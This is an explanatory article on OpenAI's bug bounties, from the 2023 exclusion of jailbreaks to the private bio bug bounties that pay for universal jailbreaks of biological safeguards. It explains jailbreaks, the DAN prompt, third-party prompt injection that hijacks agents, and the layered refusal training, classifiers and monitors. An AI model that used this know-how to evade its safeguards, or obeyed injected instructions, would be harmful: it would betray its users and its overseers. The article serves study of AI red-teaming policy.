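# OpenAI's bug bounties and jailbreaks: from the 2023 exclusion to the biosecurity challenges

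## What is a jailbreak bounty, and which programs has OpenAI run?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws that fall within published rules. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, opened its first in April 2023 but excluded jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Since July 2025, OpenAI has also run private challenges called bio bug bounties, which pay only for jailbreaks that defeat the protections against helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI vets applicants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to publish what they find.

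### How a bug bounty works

An ordinary software flaw might let a customer of an online shop see someone else's invoice. She opens her own invoice, notices that the web address ends in 1041, and changes it to 1040. The shop then displays a stranger's invoice, with his name and home address, because the software checked that she was logged in but not that the invoice was hers.

If the shop runs a bug bounty, she first checks its scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw it pays for. The invoice pages are on it, so she reports the flaw with steps to reproduce it. Someone then triages the report, which means repeating her steps, checking that nobody reported the flaw earlier, and either rejecting the report or passing it to the engineers. They rate the flaw's severity by how much damage an attacker could do and how easily. A leak of personal data that takes no skill to exploit would rate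 fairly high, and the rating sets the payment. The engineers add the missing check, somebody confirms that the trick no longer works, and the case is closed.

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty follows this pattern. When OpenAI (2023) announced it, the company hired Bugcrowd, a firm that runs such programs for others, to manage reports and rewards, and offered from $200 for a low-severity finding to $20,000 for an exceptional one. Quinn, writing for the technology news site DIGIT about OpenAI's second public program, later gave the maximum reward as $100,000. By November 2026 it was $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional critical findings, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

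Security professionals usually classify such flaws by what an attacker could damage. OpenAI's (2025) policy for listing vulnerabilities in the public CVE catalogue covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software and data. The invoice flaw clearly breaches confidentiality, but a jailbreak may not compromise any of the three.

### Jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and prompt injection

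OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, defines jailbreaks as "adversarial prompts designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance". As a harmless example, suppose a bookseller trains the chatbot on its website never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks who committed the murder in a certain book, and the chatbot declines. If the reader keeps rewording the question until the chatbot gives the name, the wording that worked is a jailbreak.

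If the pasted text works only for that one book, the bookseller has a small problem. But if the reader can paste the same text in front of a question about any novel in the shop and get the ending every time, it is a universal jailbreak, one that works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each.

The chatbot's problem lies in what the model learned, not in a software malfunction like the one on the invoice page. The reader only typed into the chat box, saw nobody else's data and gained no access to anything. An engineer can fix the invoice page by editing a few lines of code and can then test that the fix works. The chatbot has no such lines to edit. The bookseller can retrain it against the wording that the reader found, or put a filter in front of it, but another wording may work next week.

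Prompt injection is an attack on the user by a third party, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Suppose the same reader asks an AI agent, a program that browses and acts on her behalf, to collect reviews of a novel. Somebody has planted an instruction in one of the reviews, and the agent follows it and signs her up for a newsletter. When OpenAI (2026) launched the Safety Bug Bounty, its public program for abuse and safety risks, third-party prompt injection was among the risks it said it would pay for. The program defines this as attacker text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent into taking a harmful action or leaking sensitive information.

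Even OpenAI uses the terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" a little loosely. In a passage added to the GPT-5.6 system card in August 2026, it also describes "direct" prompt injection, where the user tries to get around higher-priority instructions such as those in the system message. That is close to a jailbreak. The bounty rules concern third-party prompt injection.

The first of OpenAI's biological challenges, the *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that would get answers to all ten of the company's questions from a clean chat (a new conversation with no earlier messages). A team that needed several prompts to get all ten answers could win $10,000.

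There is a practical reason for that premium. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, highlights OpenAI's finding that successful weaponization would probably take repeated questions over weeks or months. Someone whose jailbreak worked for only one question would be stuck at the next, while a universal jailbreak would keep working through the whole project, at least until somebody noticed.

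### The layers of safeguards

OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards to detect and stop misuse. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The second is a set of classifiers, separate automated monitors that can block content. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it is writing an answer and can cut the answer off. The last layer works after the fact. Automated systems search across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal, and OpenAI can act against the accounts involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a statement issued before the release of its Astra model, divides safeguards the same way, into trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and "offline detection and threat disruption".

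The layers can fail separately, so it matters which of them a tester faced. For instance, the jailbreak evaluation in the GPT-5.6 system card covers the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With the system-level classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one of the group's biological tests. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Every variant with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so an ordinary user would not have encountered the problem.

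Jailbreaking the finished product is therefore harder than jailbreaking the bare model. OpenAI made the difference explicit in its second biological challenge, the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which added the condition that the winning prompt must work "without prompting moderation". A prompt that got the model to answer but set off a monitor would not win.

### The Preparedness Framework and the High level

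OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in its version of 15 April, sets out how the company measures its models' dangerous capabilities and decides which safeguards they require. It focuses on "severe harm", by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

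Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it can give "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This help must go beyond what a novice could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, such as search engines. A model reaches the much higher Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and produce a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

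OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

The High standard is looser than its wording suggests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the definition leaves open whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The objection is fair, because those two models would pose very different dangers. The definition leaves OpenAI a good deal of judgment, and in 2025 it chose to err on the side of caution.

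In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach the High capability level in biology, and that the need for access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier to misuse, though not an absolute one. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was worried about "novice uplift", in which people with limited scientific knowledge become able to make dangerous weapons. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company did not yet see models creating entirely new biological threats.

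A month later came ChatGPT agent, the first model that OpenAI put in the High class. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as able to carry out multi-step research, operate a remote web browser and run code. According to NTI, OpenAI classified it as High because it might meaningfully help novices, and presented the decision as a precaution. Applications for the first bio bug bounty opened on 17 July 2025, the day the system card came out.

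OpenAI is now revising the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company no longer thought the framework fitted the systems it was building. The immediate causes related to cybersecurity, and the biological levels remain in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capabilities.

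### The programs, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has opened two public programs in this period and held three application-only rounds for particular models, the last of which it turned into a permanent program. That third round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), applied only to GPT-5.5 inside Codex Desktop, an application for OpenAI's coding agent. Testing was to run from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. On 9 July, before that round had ended, OpenAI (2026) announced the ongoing Bio Bounty Program and doubled the main reward for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6.

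| Announced | Program | What it pays for | Top reward | Open to | Jailbreaks in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2023 | Security Bug Bounty | Conventional security flaws | $20,000 at launch; $172,000 with bonuses by November 2026 | Public | No |
| 17 July 2025 | Bio bug bounty, ChatGPT agent | One prompt that clears ten questions | $25,000 | Vetted applicants, under NDA | Biological only |
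| 5 September 2025 | Bio bug bounty, GPT-5 | One prompt that clears ten questions | $25,000 | Vetted applicants, under NDA | Biological only |
| 25 March 2026 | Safety Bug Bounty | Abuse and safety risks, many of them in AI agents | $7,500 | Public | No |
| 23 April 2026 | Bio bug bounty, GPT-5.5 | One prompt that clears five questions | $25,000, raised to $50,000 in July | Vetted applicants, under NDA | Biological only |
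| 9 July 2026 | Bio Bounty Program, GPT-5.6 onward | A universal jailbreak of the biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Vetted applicants, under NDA | Biological only |

The $7,500 figure for the Safety Bug Bounty comes from Quinn. The September date is when the GPT-5 round was announced, though applications had opened on 25 August.

The biological rounds stretch the term "bug bounty" somewhat. Their main prize is a fixed sum with no severity scale behind it, and the first three promised that sum only to the first person or team to succeed. They also had closing dates for applications, which made them more like contests than standing offers. The July 2026 program is nearer to the usual meaning, since it takes applications on a rolling basis and has no announced end. Entry is still narrow. OpenAI invites people it already trusts as biological red-teamers and considers applications from others. (Red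 teaming is attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find its weaknesses.)

OpenAI began paying for biological jailbreaks in July 2025, but this was not a simple change of mind. Eight months later it opened the Safety Bug Bounty, a public program for AI safety rather than ordinary security, which also excluded jailbreaks. In the announcement, OpenAI put jailbreaks out of scope and, in the same sentence, mentioned its private campaigns on "certain harm types", with biological risk in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as the examples.

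Talking a model out of a refusal can therefore earn $50,000 or nothing, depending on what the model was refusing to do and whether OpenAI had admitted the researcher beforehand. The $50,000 is more than six times the largest reward in the Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI now pays a lot for one narrow class of jailbreak, though its public programs still don't pay for jailbreaks.

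## What did the 2023 program exclude, and why?

OpenAI opened the Security Bug Bounty on 11 April 2023, three weeks after a bug in ChatGPT had shown some customers' data to other customers. The company would pay for reports of flaws of that kind. It would not pay for jailbreaks that got ChatGPT to explain how to do something harmful, because it thought bounties were the wrong tool for problems that engineers cannot fix directly. Jailbreaks were awkward to handle as bounty reports for this reason, but that does not justify paying nothing for them.

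### The month before the launch

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that ChatGPT used to fetch stored data. If a user's request was cancelled at the wrong moment, the reply could go to somebody else. For nine hours the bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of active subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. The flaw and its repair were much like those on the shop's invoice page. The library's maintainers patched it, and OpenAI added a check that the returned data belonged to the user who had asked for it.

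Other security problems came to light that month. Someone using the name rez0 found more than 80 secret plugins, add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services, according to SC Media's *OpenAI to pay up to $20,000 for ChatGPT bug bounty program*. Gal Nagli, a researcher active on Bugcrowd, replied that he would help OpenAI catch such cases if it offered a paid bounty. Nagli had reported a flaw that could have let an attacker take over a user's account, according to Paganini's *OpenAI launched a bug bounty program* (2023).

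Jailbreaks were in the news too. Earlier in the year, people had used a prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now") to make GPT-3.5 produce slurs. Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, got past GPT-4's safeguards less than two days after its release in March, according to Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia*. Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, ran a website that collected jailbreak prompts.

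OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman hinted in a Twitter reply to Albert that the company might start a bug bounty or a network of red teamers. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," he wrote. Readers of the exchange could reasonably have expected a bounty that covered jailbreaks.

### The terms and the first day

The program launched in April covered ChatGPT, including logins, subscriptions and OpenAI's own plugins. It also covered the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models, and any confidential OpenAI information exposed through suppliers such as Google Workspace or Stripe. It excluded plugins written by other people. GBHackers' *OpenAI Launched Bug Bounty Program* lists eligible flaws including data exposure, payment bugs and ways to query models not available to the public.

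OpenAI used Bugcrowd's standard taxonomy for rating flaws to set an initial priority level for most reports, but kept the right to raise or lower any rating. It paid $200 to $500 for flaws at P4, the lowest level listed, and $2,000 to $6,500 for those at P1, the highest. Only exceptional finds could earn the $20,000 maximum.

Researchers also had to keep the details of what they found confidential until OpenAI's security team authorized their release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of a report, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). Hypertext, a South African technology site, slightly overstated the rule when it reported that the program did not allow disclosure.

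About a day after the launch, Bugcrowd's page showed 14 rewarded flaws and an average payout of $1,287.50. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, and one was $6,500, as Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*. More than 500 people had signed up.

These figures are rough. Hypertext says the average covers "the last three months", far longer than the public program had existed. Inquirer Technology's *The ChatGPT Bug Bounty Program Could Earn You $20,000* (2023) had earlier reported 11 flaws averaging $1,860. Eleven rewards at that average total $20,460, while 14 at the later average total $18,025. The total cannot have fallen as rewards were added, so at least one of the averages must exclude some flaws. Still, the typical early reward was clearly a few hundred dollars.

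### What OpenAI would not pay for

The fullest copy of the exclusions is in BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security*. Under safety issues, OpenAI ruled out jailbreaks, with DAN as its example, and also getting the model to:

- say bad things to the user
- tell the user how to do bad things
- write malicious code.

The program put hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, in a separate list. The list covered cases where a model pretends to do bad things, reveal secrets or be a computer running code. Researchers could not report any of these through Bugcrowd or earn money for them.

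The exclusions applied regardless of how harmful the output was. A prompt that got ChatGPT to insult its user and a prompt that got it to explain how to make a weapon were equally out of scope.

OpenAI would reward an issue with the content of prompts and responses only if it had an "additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service in scope. For example, if someone told ChatGPT to act as a computer and list its files, it might well invent a convincing list. The person might believe they had broken into a server, but they would earn nothing. If their prompt instead made one of OpenAI's own plugins return a file from another customer's account, OpenAI could check that the file was real, and they would have a security flaw to report.

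The exception therefore depended on how an issue affected OpenAI's systems and its customers' data. A jailbreak that produced working instructions for a crime would not qualify, however dangerous the instructions, because the harm would occur elsewhere.

OpenAI directed people to report anything on the two lists through a separate form, which offered no reward, so its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. According to Vice, OpenAI had accepted bug reports without paying for them before April, so the new program changed nothing for people who found flaws in the model.

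### How good was OpenAI's reason?

OpenAI wrote that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that addressing them often takes "substantial research and a broader approach". By this reasoning, people should report them somewhere other than the bounty program. The argument rests on an unstated assumption that bounties suit separate flaws that engineers can fix directly.

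The claim that model flaws are not discrete is fairly strong. Suppose forty readers each send the bookseller a different wording that gets the chatbot to name the murderer. It is unclear whether they have found one flaw or forty. Paying only the first reader might mean refusing people who found something new, while paying all forty would encourage more submissions with only a few words changed. In ordinary software, two reports describe the same flaw if one code change fixes both. Retraining the chatbot is a much less clear test because it may stop only some of the forty wordings. OpenAI's rules promised credit to anyone who reported a "unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change", a condition that few jailbreaks could clearly meet.

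OpenAI also had no ready-made price list for jailbreaks. Bugcrowd's taxonomy rates damage to systems and data, and offers little help in rating how bad it is for a chatbot to write malicious code. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, had already urged AI developers to try "bias and safety bounties" and listed how much to pay for different severities as the first issue to settle. But OpenAI could have written its own scale, even a crude one. It had already reserved the right to overrule Bugcrowd's ratings, so even payments for ordinary flaws could depend on its judgment.

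The claim that engineers cannot directly fix model flaws is about half right. Vice ran Kumar's GPT-4 prompts again a week after receiving them. A request that had produced instructions for overdosing on pills now produced advice on overcoming addiction to them. Another answer still opened with a hateful statement about atheists, then turned round and ended with a plea for tolerance. Kumar said that his attack no longer drew out hate speech against minorities so easily. So OpenAI apparently could do something about a particular jailbreak within days, but the repair was patchy. (One rerun is weak evidence in any case, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different days.)

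GPT-4 as a whole shows the same pattern. Albert found it harder to jailbreak than GPT-3.5 because a class of older prompts had stopped working, yet Kumar had needed less than two days to find one that worked. A company that paid for each successful variant could keep paying for a long time without making the model much safer. OpenAI still uses this test in its 2026 Safety Bug Bounty, where it may reward a flaw outside the listed categories if the report includes "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

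The argument's weakest part is its unstated assumption that a bounty should pay only for what a company can fix. Brundage and colleagues had already rejected this assumption, writing that a developer might pay for information even when no fix was ready, because accurate documentation is valuable to the system's users. By 2023 Brundage was OpenAI's head of policy research, so this was not an outsider's view.

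Twitter had already offered bounties for a problem that, like jailbreaks, is not a discrete bug. In July 2021, it offered to pay researchers who could identify biases in the algorithm that cropped its users' images, according to *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021).

A better defence of the exclusion is that OpenAI could not have handled the number of reports. Melissa Bischoping, a director at the security firm Tanium, told SiliconANGLE that companies often limit scope so that they can triage and follow up every report, and that the scope may change later. She added that harmful output was a real risk but rarely counted as a specific bug. Finding an account-takeover flaw takes some skill, but anyone with a ChatGPT account could try to make it produce harmful output, and many would have tried with rewards starting at $200.

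There was also little practical experience with outside testing. In May, Fortune (2023) reported on a public test of chatbots planned for DEF CON, a hacker conference. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, said of outside testing, "We need to get practice at figuring out how to do this."

These reasons justify keeping jailbreaks out of the Bugcrowd queue in April 2023, but not leaving them to a form that paid nothing, because OpenAI could have set up a small separate bounty program with its own rules and a fixed budget.

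### The case for paying

In March, Kumar had told Vice that OpenAI should take red teaming more seriously and start with a bug bounty or a larger, more varied red team, "somewhat how web bug bounty operates now". Albert wanted more people to test the models because he worried that AI companies would decide the values of later ones in private. On this view, the rude answers of 2023 mattered little in themselves, but collecting them would give enough people practice at testing before a model could do real damage.

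In a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, written between January and June 2023, Patrick Levermore concluded that AI developers should probably try safety bounties, though he expected them to do less for AI safety than bug bounties do for computer security. He largely agreed with OpenAI about fixes, since many problems would have to wait for a future version of the model and the people who reported them would see little result. But he thought a report could be useful even if it didn't lead to a fix, because a developer with many reports could see which kinds of attack were easiest and work on those. Bounties would also bring in new people, some of whom might go on to test models for a living.

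In one of the formats Levermore recommended, about twenty vetted people under an NDA would spend a week testing a company's unreleased models for prizes of up to $100,000. OpenAI's bio bug bounties, which began two years later, also vet participants and require secrecy, but they test released products. Levermore warned that as models became more capable, a bounty might lead its own participants to produce something dangerous, and that at some point the risk could outweigh the benefit.

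Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, called the program's non-disclosure requirement "shortsighted" in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. She said that the best researchers refuse to sign NDAs when payment isn't guaranteed, and that the public should know about any flaw a company chooses not to fix. OpenAI declined to comment to TechTarget on its disclosure practices.

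Moussouris was talking about security flaws, but her objection would apply more strongly to jailbreaks, which are more likely to stay unfixed. Levermore worried about this too. People were posting jailbreaks openly in early 2023, and he thought these public failures helped persuade policymakers that AI was risky. A bounty that bought the reports and kept them private would have stopped some of these posts. Excluding jailbreaks therefore had a benefit that OpenAI didn't mention, because nobody gave up a reward by publishing one.

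After the launch, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the US Congress establish bounties for AI safety and a legal safe harbor for outside researchers. It argued that companies tested their models before release but not adequately afterwards.

### Where OpenAI looked for model flaws instead

OpenAI had already held an open competition for reports about the model, the *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), which invited users to submit harmful or untruthful answers between 30 November and 31 December 2022. Up to twenty winners would each receive $500 in API credits, which they could not exchange for cash. Three OpenAI employees judged the entries on three equally weighted criteria: what OpenAI could learn from an entry about harms in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", how novel it was, and whether it suggested new ways to gather feedback from more people. The score for non-adversarial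 harms broke ties. Jailbreaks are adversarial by definition, so they were a poor fit for this contest too.

The result gives some support to OpenAI's caution. According to Levermore, the contest drew 1,500 entries for $10,000 in credits, or about $7 an entry. One researcher he spoke to felt that the entries gave OpenAI's staff more examples of known problems but no valuable new insights. If every entry had qualified for the April program's minimum reward of $200, OpenAI would have paid $300,000.

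But the same researcher mostly blamed OpenAI's design of the contest, and would in future ask each entrant for a portfolio of examples pointing to one specific problem. OpenAI's staff had spent only about two days on the prize criteria. The contest is therefore better evidence against designing a contest hastily than against paying people for finding model flaws.

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI paid invited specialists to look for harmful behavior. Levermore estimates that it spent ten to a hundred times as long on outside red teaming and auditing of that model as on the contest. The testers asked, among other things, how to build weapons of mass destruction, according to Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*. One of them, the researcher Aviv Ovadya, said that red teaming was incredibly important but "far from sufficient".

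In September 2023 OpenAI formalized this with the Red Teaming Network, the second of the two ideas Brockman had suggested in March. OpenAI took applications until 1 December from experts in some thirty fields, including biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and law, and did not require experience with AI. It would call on members when a project suited them, for perhaps five to ten hours a year. Members worked under NDAs, some of them indefinite, although the company noted that it had published many earlier findings itself. It promised to pay for time spent on projects but published no rate.

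Paying by the hour avoids most of the problems OpenAI had raised with bounties. Nobody has to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same or what each is worth, and testers are paid even if they find nothing or the company can't repair the model. But OpenAI chooses the testers, so the method reaches few people like Kumar, who found his jailbreak without being asked. By the end of 2023, OpenAI was paying selected experts this way, but its Security Bug Bounty did not pay for jailbreaks.

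## How do the biosecurity challenges work?

The bio bug bounties combine two methods OpenAI was already using in 2023. OpenAI chooses who can take part, as in the Red Teaming Network, and pays for results instead of hours, as in the Security Bug Bounty.

OpenAI has published the prizes, the dates and, for the first three rounds, the number of questions, but almost nothing about how it judges an entry. People must therefore decide whether to enter without knowing exactly what would win. The money is also poor for an average entrant, though paying this way makes good sense for OpenAI.

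### Getting in

The first round, in July 2025, was on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI asked each applicant for a name, an affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Applicants and any collaborators also needed existing ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI wanted people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk, so a security researcher could apply without knowing much biology.

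Asking for a plan was slightly odd, because OpenAI keeps the questions private and the applicant had to explain how she would get the model to answer them before she knew what they were. Still, a universal jailbreak should work whatever the question, and even a short plan might help OpenAI tell experienced testers from curious ones. By July 2026 OpenAI listed only name, affiliation and experience as application requirements. The form also asks for the applicant's country, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026).

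OpenAI has not published which trusted red-teamers it invites directly, how it vets newcomers or how many of each it admits.

The first round accepted applications for twelve days. LatestLY's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Programme* (2025) gave the second round's deadline as 8 September, but OpenAI later gave 15 September, so the company apparently added a week. The GPT-5.5 round stayed open for two months. OpenAI told applicants who missed that round's first cohort that it might accept them into a later one, and in July 2026 it carried over all the round's applicants to the new program.

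If OpenAI accepts the researcher, she signs the NDA before she gets access to the testing platform, according to Pakistan Today. The agreement covers every prompt she writes, every answer the model gives, her findings and her communications with OpenAI. Its terms are the same whether or not she wins the prize.

### The attempt

The bookseller from the earlier example could run a harmless version of the contest. He would offer the main prize for one text that gets his chatbot to name the murderers in ten detective novels. A text that works for only nine wouldn't win it.

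Claims are easy to check because the rules require the text to work from a clean chat. The bookseller can paste the winning text into a new conversation himself and see whether he gets the same result.

Even so, several practical points remain unclear in OpenAI's version. It has not published:

- how many attempts an entrant may make
- whether she asks all the questions in one chat or opens a new chat for each
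- whether a prompt has to work more than once.

Pakistan Today reported that the jailbreak must work "consistently" across the set of questions. But a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on different tries, so a prompt that gets through every question one day could fail the next.

Entering a challenge could also put a person's account at risk. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that repeatedly seek prohibited biological help, which entrants have to do. OpenAI presumably makes an exception for people testing through its platform, but the published rules don't promise one.

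### Judging and payment

OpenAI requires a prompt to "successfully answer" the questions but doesn't define success. Suppose the bookseller's chatbot names a murderer for all ten novels but gets two wrong. The reader has won if the bookseller was testing whether the chatbot would refuse, but not if the test was whether it would reveal all ten endings.

Answers about biology are harder to grade than names because they can be accurate but too vague to use, or detailed but wrong at an important step. SecureBio dealt with a related problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, using a jury of AI models to identify "soft" refusals, replies that do not openly decline but give no substantive answer.

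OpenAI uses a fuller grading method for some of its other testers. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it had four private red-teaming organizations look for jailbreaks. OpenAI first assessed how much prohibited help a jailbreak made available, then how much it reduced the model's ability to do the task, because a model that stops refusing may also perform worse. These testers worked through a special interface and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. The published bounty rules don't promise entrants that feedback or grading method.

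The rules also omit who judges the entries, how long judging takes and whether an entrant can appeal. They do make clear that an entrant may receive no money. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the application page for the second round, lists the value of the award as "$0.00 to $25,000.00".

OpenAI may well explain all this to people after they sign. By then, though, they have already agreed to keep their work secret.

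### What changed from round to round

| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Bio Bounty Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5; product not specified | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | GPT-5.6 from 9 July 2026 |
| Questions | Ten, biological and chemical | Ten, biological and chemical | Five, on biosafety | "Predefined biosafety challenge"; number not published |
| Condition about moderation | None published | "Without prompting moderation" | "Without prompting moderation" | Not restated |
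| Prize for a universal jailbreak | $25,000 to the first | $25,000 to the first | $25,000 to the first, raised to $50,000 on 9 July | $50,000 |
| Prize for using several prompts | $10,000 to the first team | $10,000 to the first team | None | None |
| Partial awards | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Applications | 17–29 July 2025 | 25 August–15 September 2025 | 23 April–22 June 2026 | Rolling, from 9 July 2026 |
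| Testing | From 29 July 2025 | From 16 September 2025 | 28 April–27 July 2026 | No end date published |

OpenAI has not publicly explained most of these changes, so the reasons for them are partly guesswork.

The moderation condition, new in the GPT-5 round, may have changed little in practice. If a monitor blocks an answer completely, the entrant never sees it and can't claim it. The condition would matter more if part of an answer appeared before the monitor cut it off, or if a monitor flagged an answer without blocking it.

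It is also unclear which monitor's flag would disqualify an entry. In the system OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a second model decides whether the response is dangerous enough to block. OpenAI used earlier versions of the first classifier with GPT-5.5 and previous models. A real answer to a biosafety question is about biology, so the first classifier should flag it even if it is harmless. Winning would be close to impossible if that flag disqualified an entry, so OpenAI more likely means that nothing may block the answer.

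The GPT-5.5 round changed the most. It dropped chemistry, which fits OpenAI's general approach of prioritizing biological tests on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones. It also halved the number of questions, but OpenAI did not say why.

Dropping the $10,000 prize made the round stricter. From GPT-5.5 onward, a team that needed several prompts could receive only a discretionary award. OpenAI may have dropped the prize because it had become too easy to win, since a team can work on five separate prompts one at a time until each succeeds. Or OpenAI may have had less use for narrow jailbreaks.

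Restricting the round to Codex Desktop made it less informative about OpenAI's other products. A prompt that worked in the ChatGPT app but failed in Codex would not qualify. OpenAI's enforcement against accounts also varies by product, so a prompt that worked in Codex might lead to action against the user's account sooner in another product.

In its July 2026 announcement, OpenAI dropped the word "first" from its description of the main prize. It may now pay several winners, or it may only have shortened the notice. OpenAI also did not explain whether one prompt that defeated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 would earn $50,000 or $100,000.

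### Which models are in scope now?

OpenAI described the new program as covering its frontier models "starting with GPT‑5.6 and going forward", but committed only to keeping GPT-5.6 in scope after testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. It said it would tell its researchers about any later changes. Pakistan Today interpreted the description more broadly, to mean that the program would cover GPT-5.6 and future models after that date.

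GPT-5.6 is therefore the only model that OpenAI has publicly confirmed is in scope since the end of July. On 29 October 2026, eight weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's website still had the July text. OpenAI may have added newer models and told only the participants, whose NDAs would prevent them from disclosing it.

If OpenAI has not added the GPT-6 models to the program, the program is out of date. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra and its smaller siblings, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High capability in biology, so the reason for testing GPT-5.6 applies to them as well. It also describes Astra as much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the monitors differ too, because OpenAI trains separate classifiers for each model to monitor its internal activity. OpenAI might therefore learn fairly little about Astra from a prompt that jailbreaks GPT-5.6.

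### Are five questions easier than ten?

As an illustration, suppose a prompt succeeds on each question with probability 0.8, and that success on one question makes success on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it clears all ten questions is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times over:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

For five questions the chance is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

On these assumptions, halving the number of questions triples the entrant's chance of success.

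In practice, however, successes on different questions are correlated. The questions come from the same field, the same prompt accompanies each one, and the same model and monitors have to stop it. A prompt that gets past those safeguards on one question probably exploits a weakness that also affects the next.

Suppose half of all prompts are strong and succeed on each question with probability 0.98, while the other half are weak and succeed with probability 0.62. The average is still 0.8, but a prompt picked at random succeeds on all ten questions with probability 0.41 and on all five with probability 0.50. The number of questions makes much less difference here because strong prompts usually pass either set and weak ones usually fail both. If every prompt worked on either all questions or none, the number would make no difference.

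The GPT-5.5 round may have been only slightly easier than the earlier ones, or even harder, because OpenAI could have kept the five most difficult questions and was also testing a newer model.

The unpublished rule about repeat attempts could matter more than the number of questions. In the simple case, if an entrant may run the same prompt ten times but needs only one perfect run, her chance rises from 0.33 to 0.98 with five questions, and from 0.11 to 0.68 with ten. If the judges instead allow only two tries and require both to be perfect, her chance falls to about 0.11 with five questions and 0.01 with ten.

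### Is the prize worth an entrant's time?

As a second example, suppose 50 equally able teams compete for $25,000, and there is a 50% chance that one of them wins. OpenAI then pays $12,500 on average, or $250 per team. A team that spends 40 hours on the problem can expect $6.25 an hour, shared among its members.

Doubling the prize doubles each team's expected reward to $500 if no more teams enter. But a larger prize should attract more teams. If 100 teams compete independently, the chance that nobody wins falls from one half to one quarter, and each team's expected reward is $375.

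Some teams are more able than others. A team that reasonably puts its chance of winning at one in five has an expected payout of $5,000 from the original prize, which might justify a week or two of work. The contest suits people who already have a promising jailbreak, or who study these attacks anyway and would enjoy the problem. It is a bad deal for a competent professional with no special advantage, who could work the same hours for a known rate.

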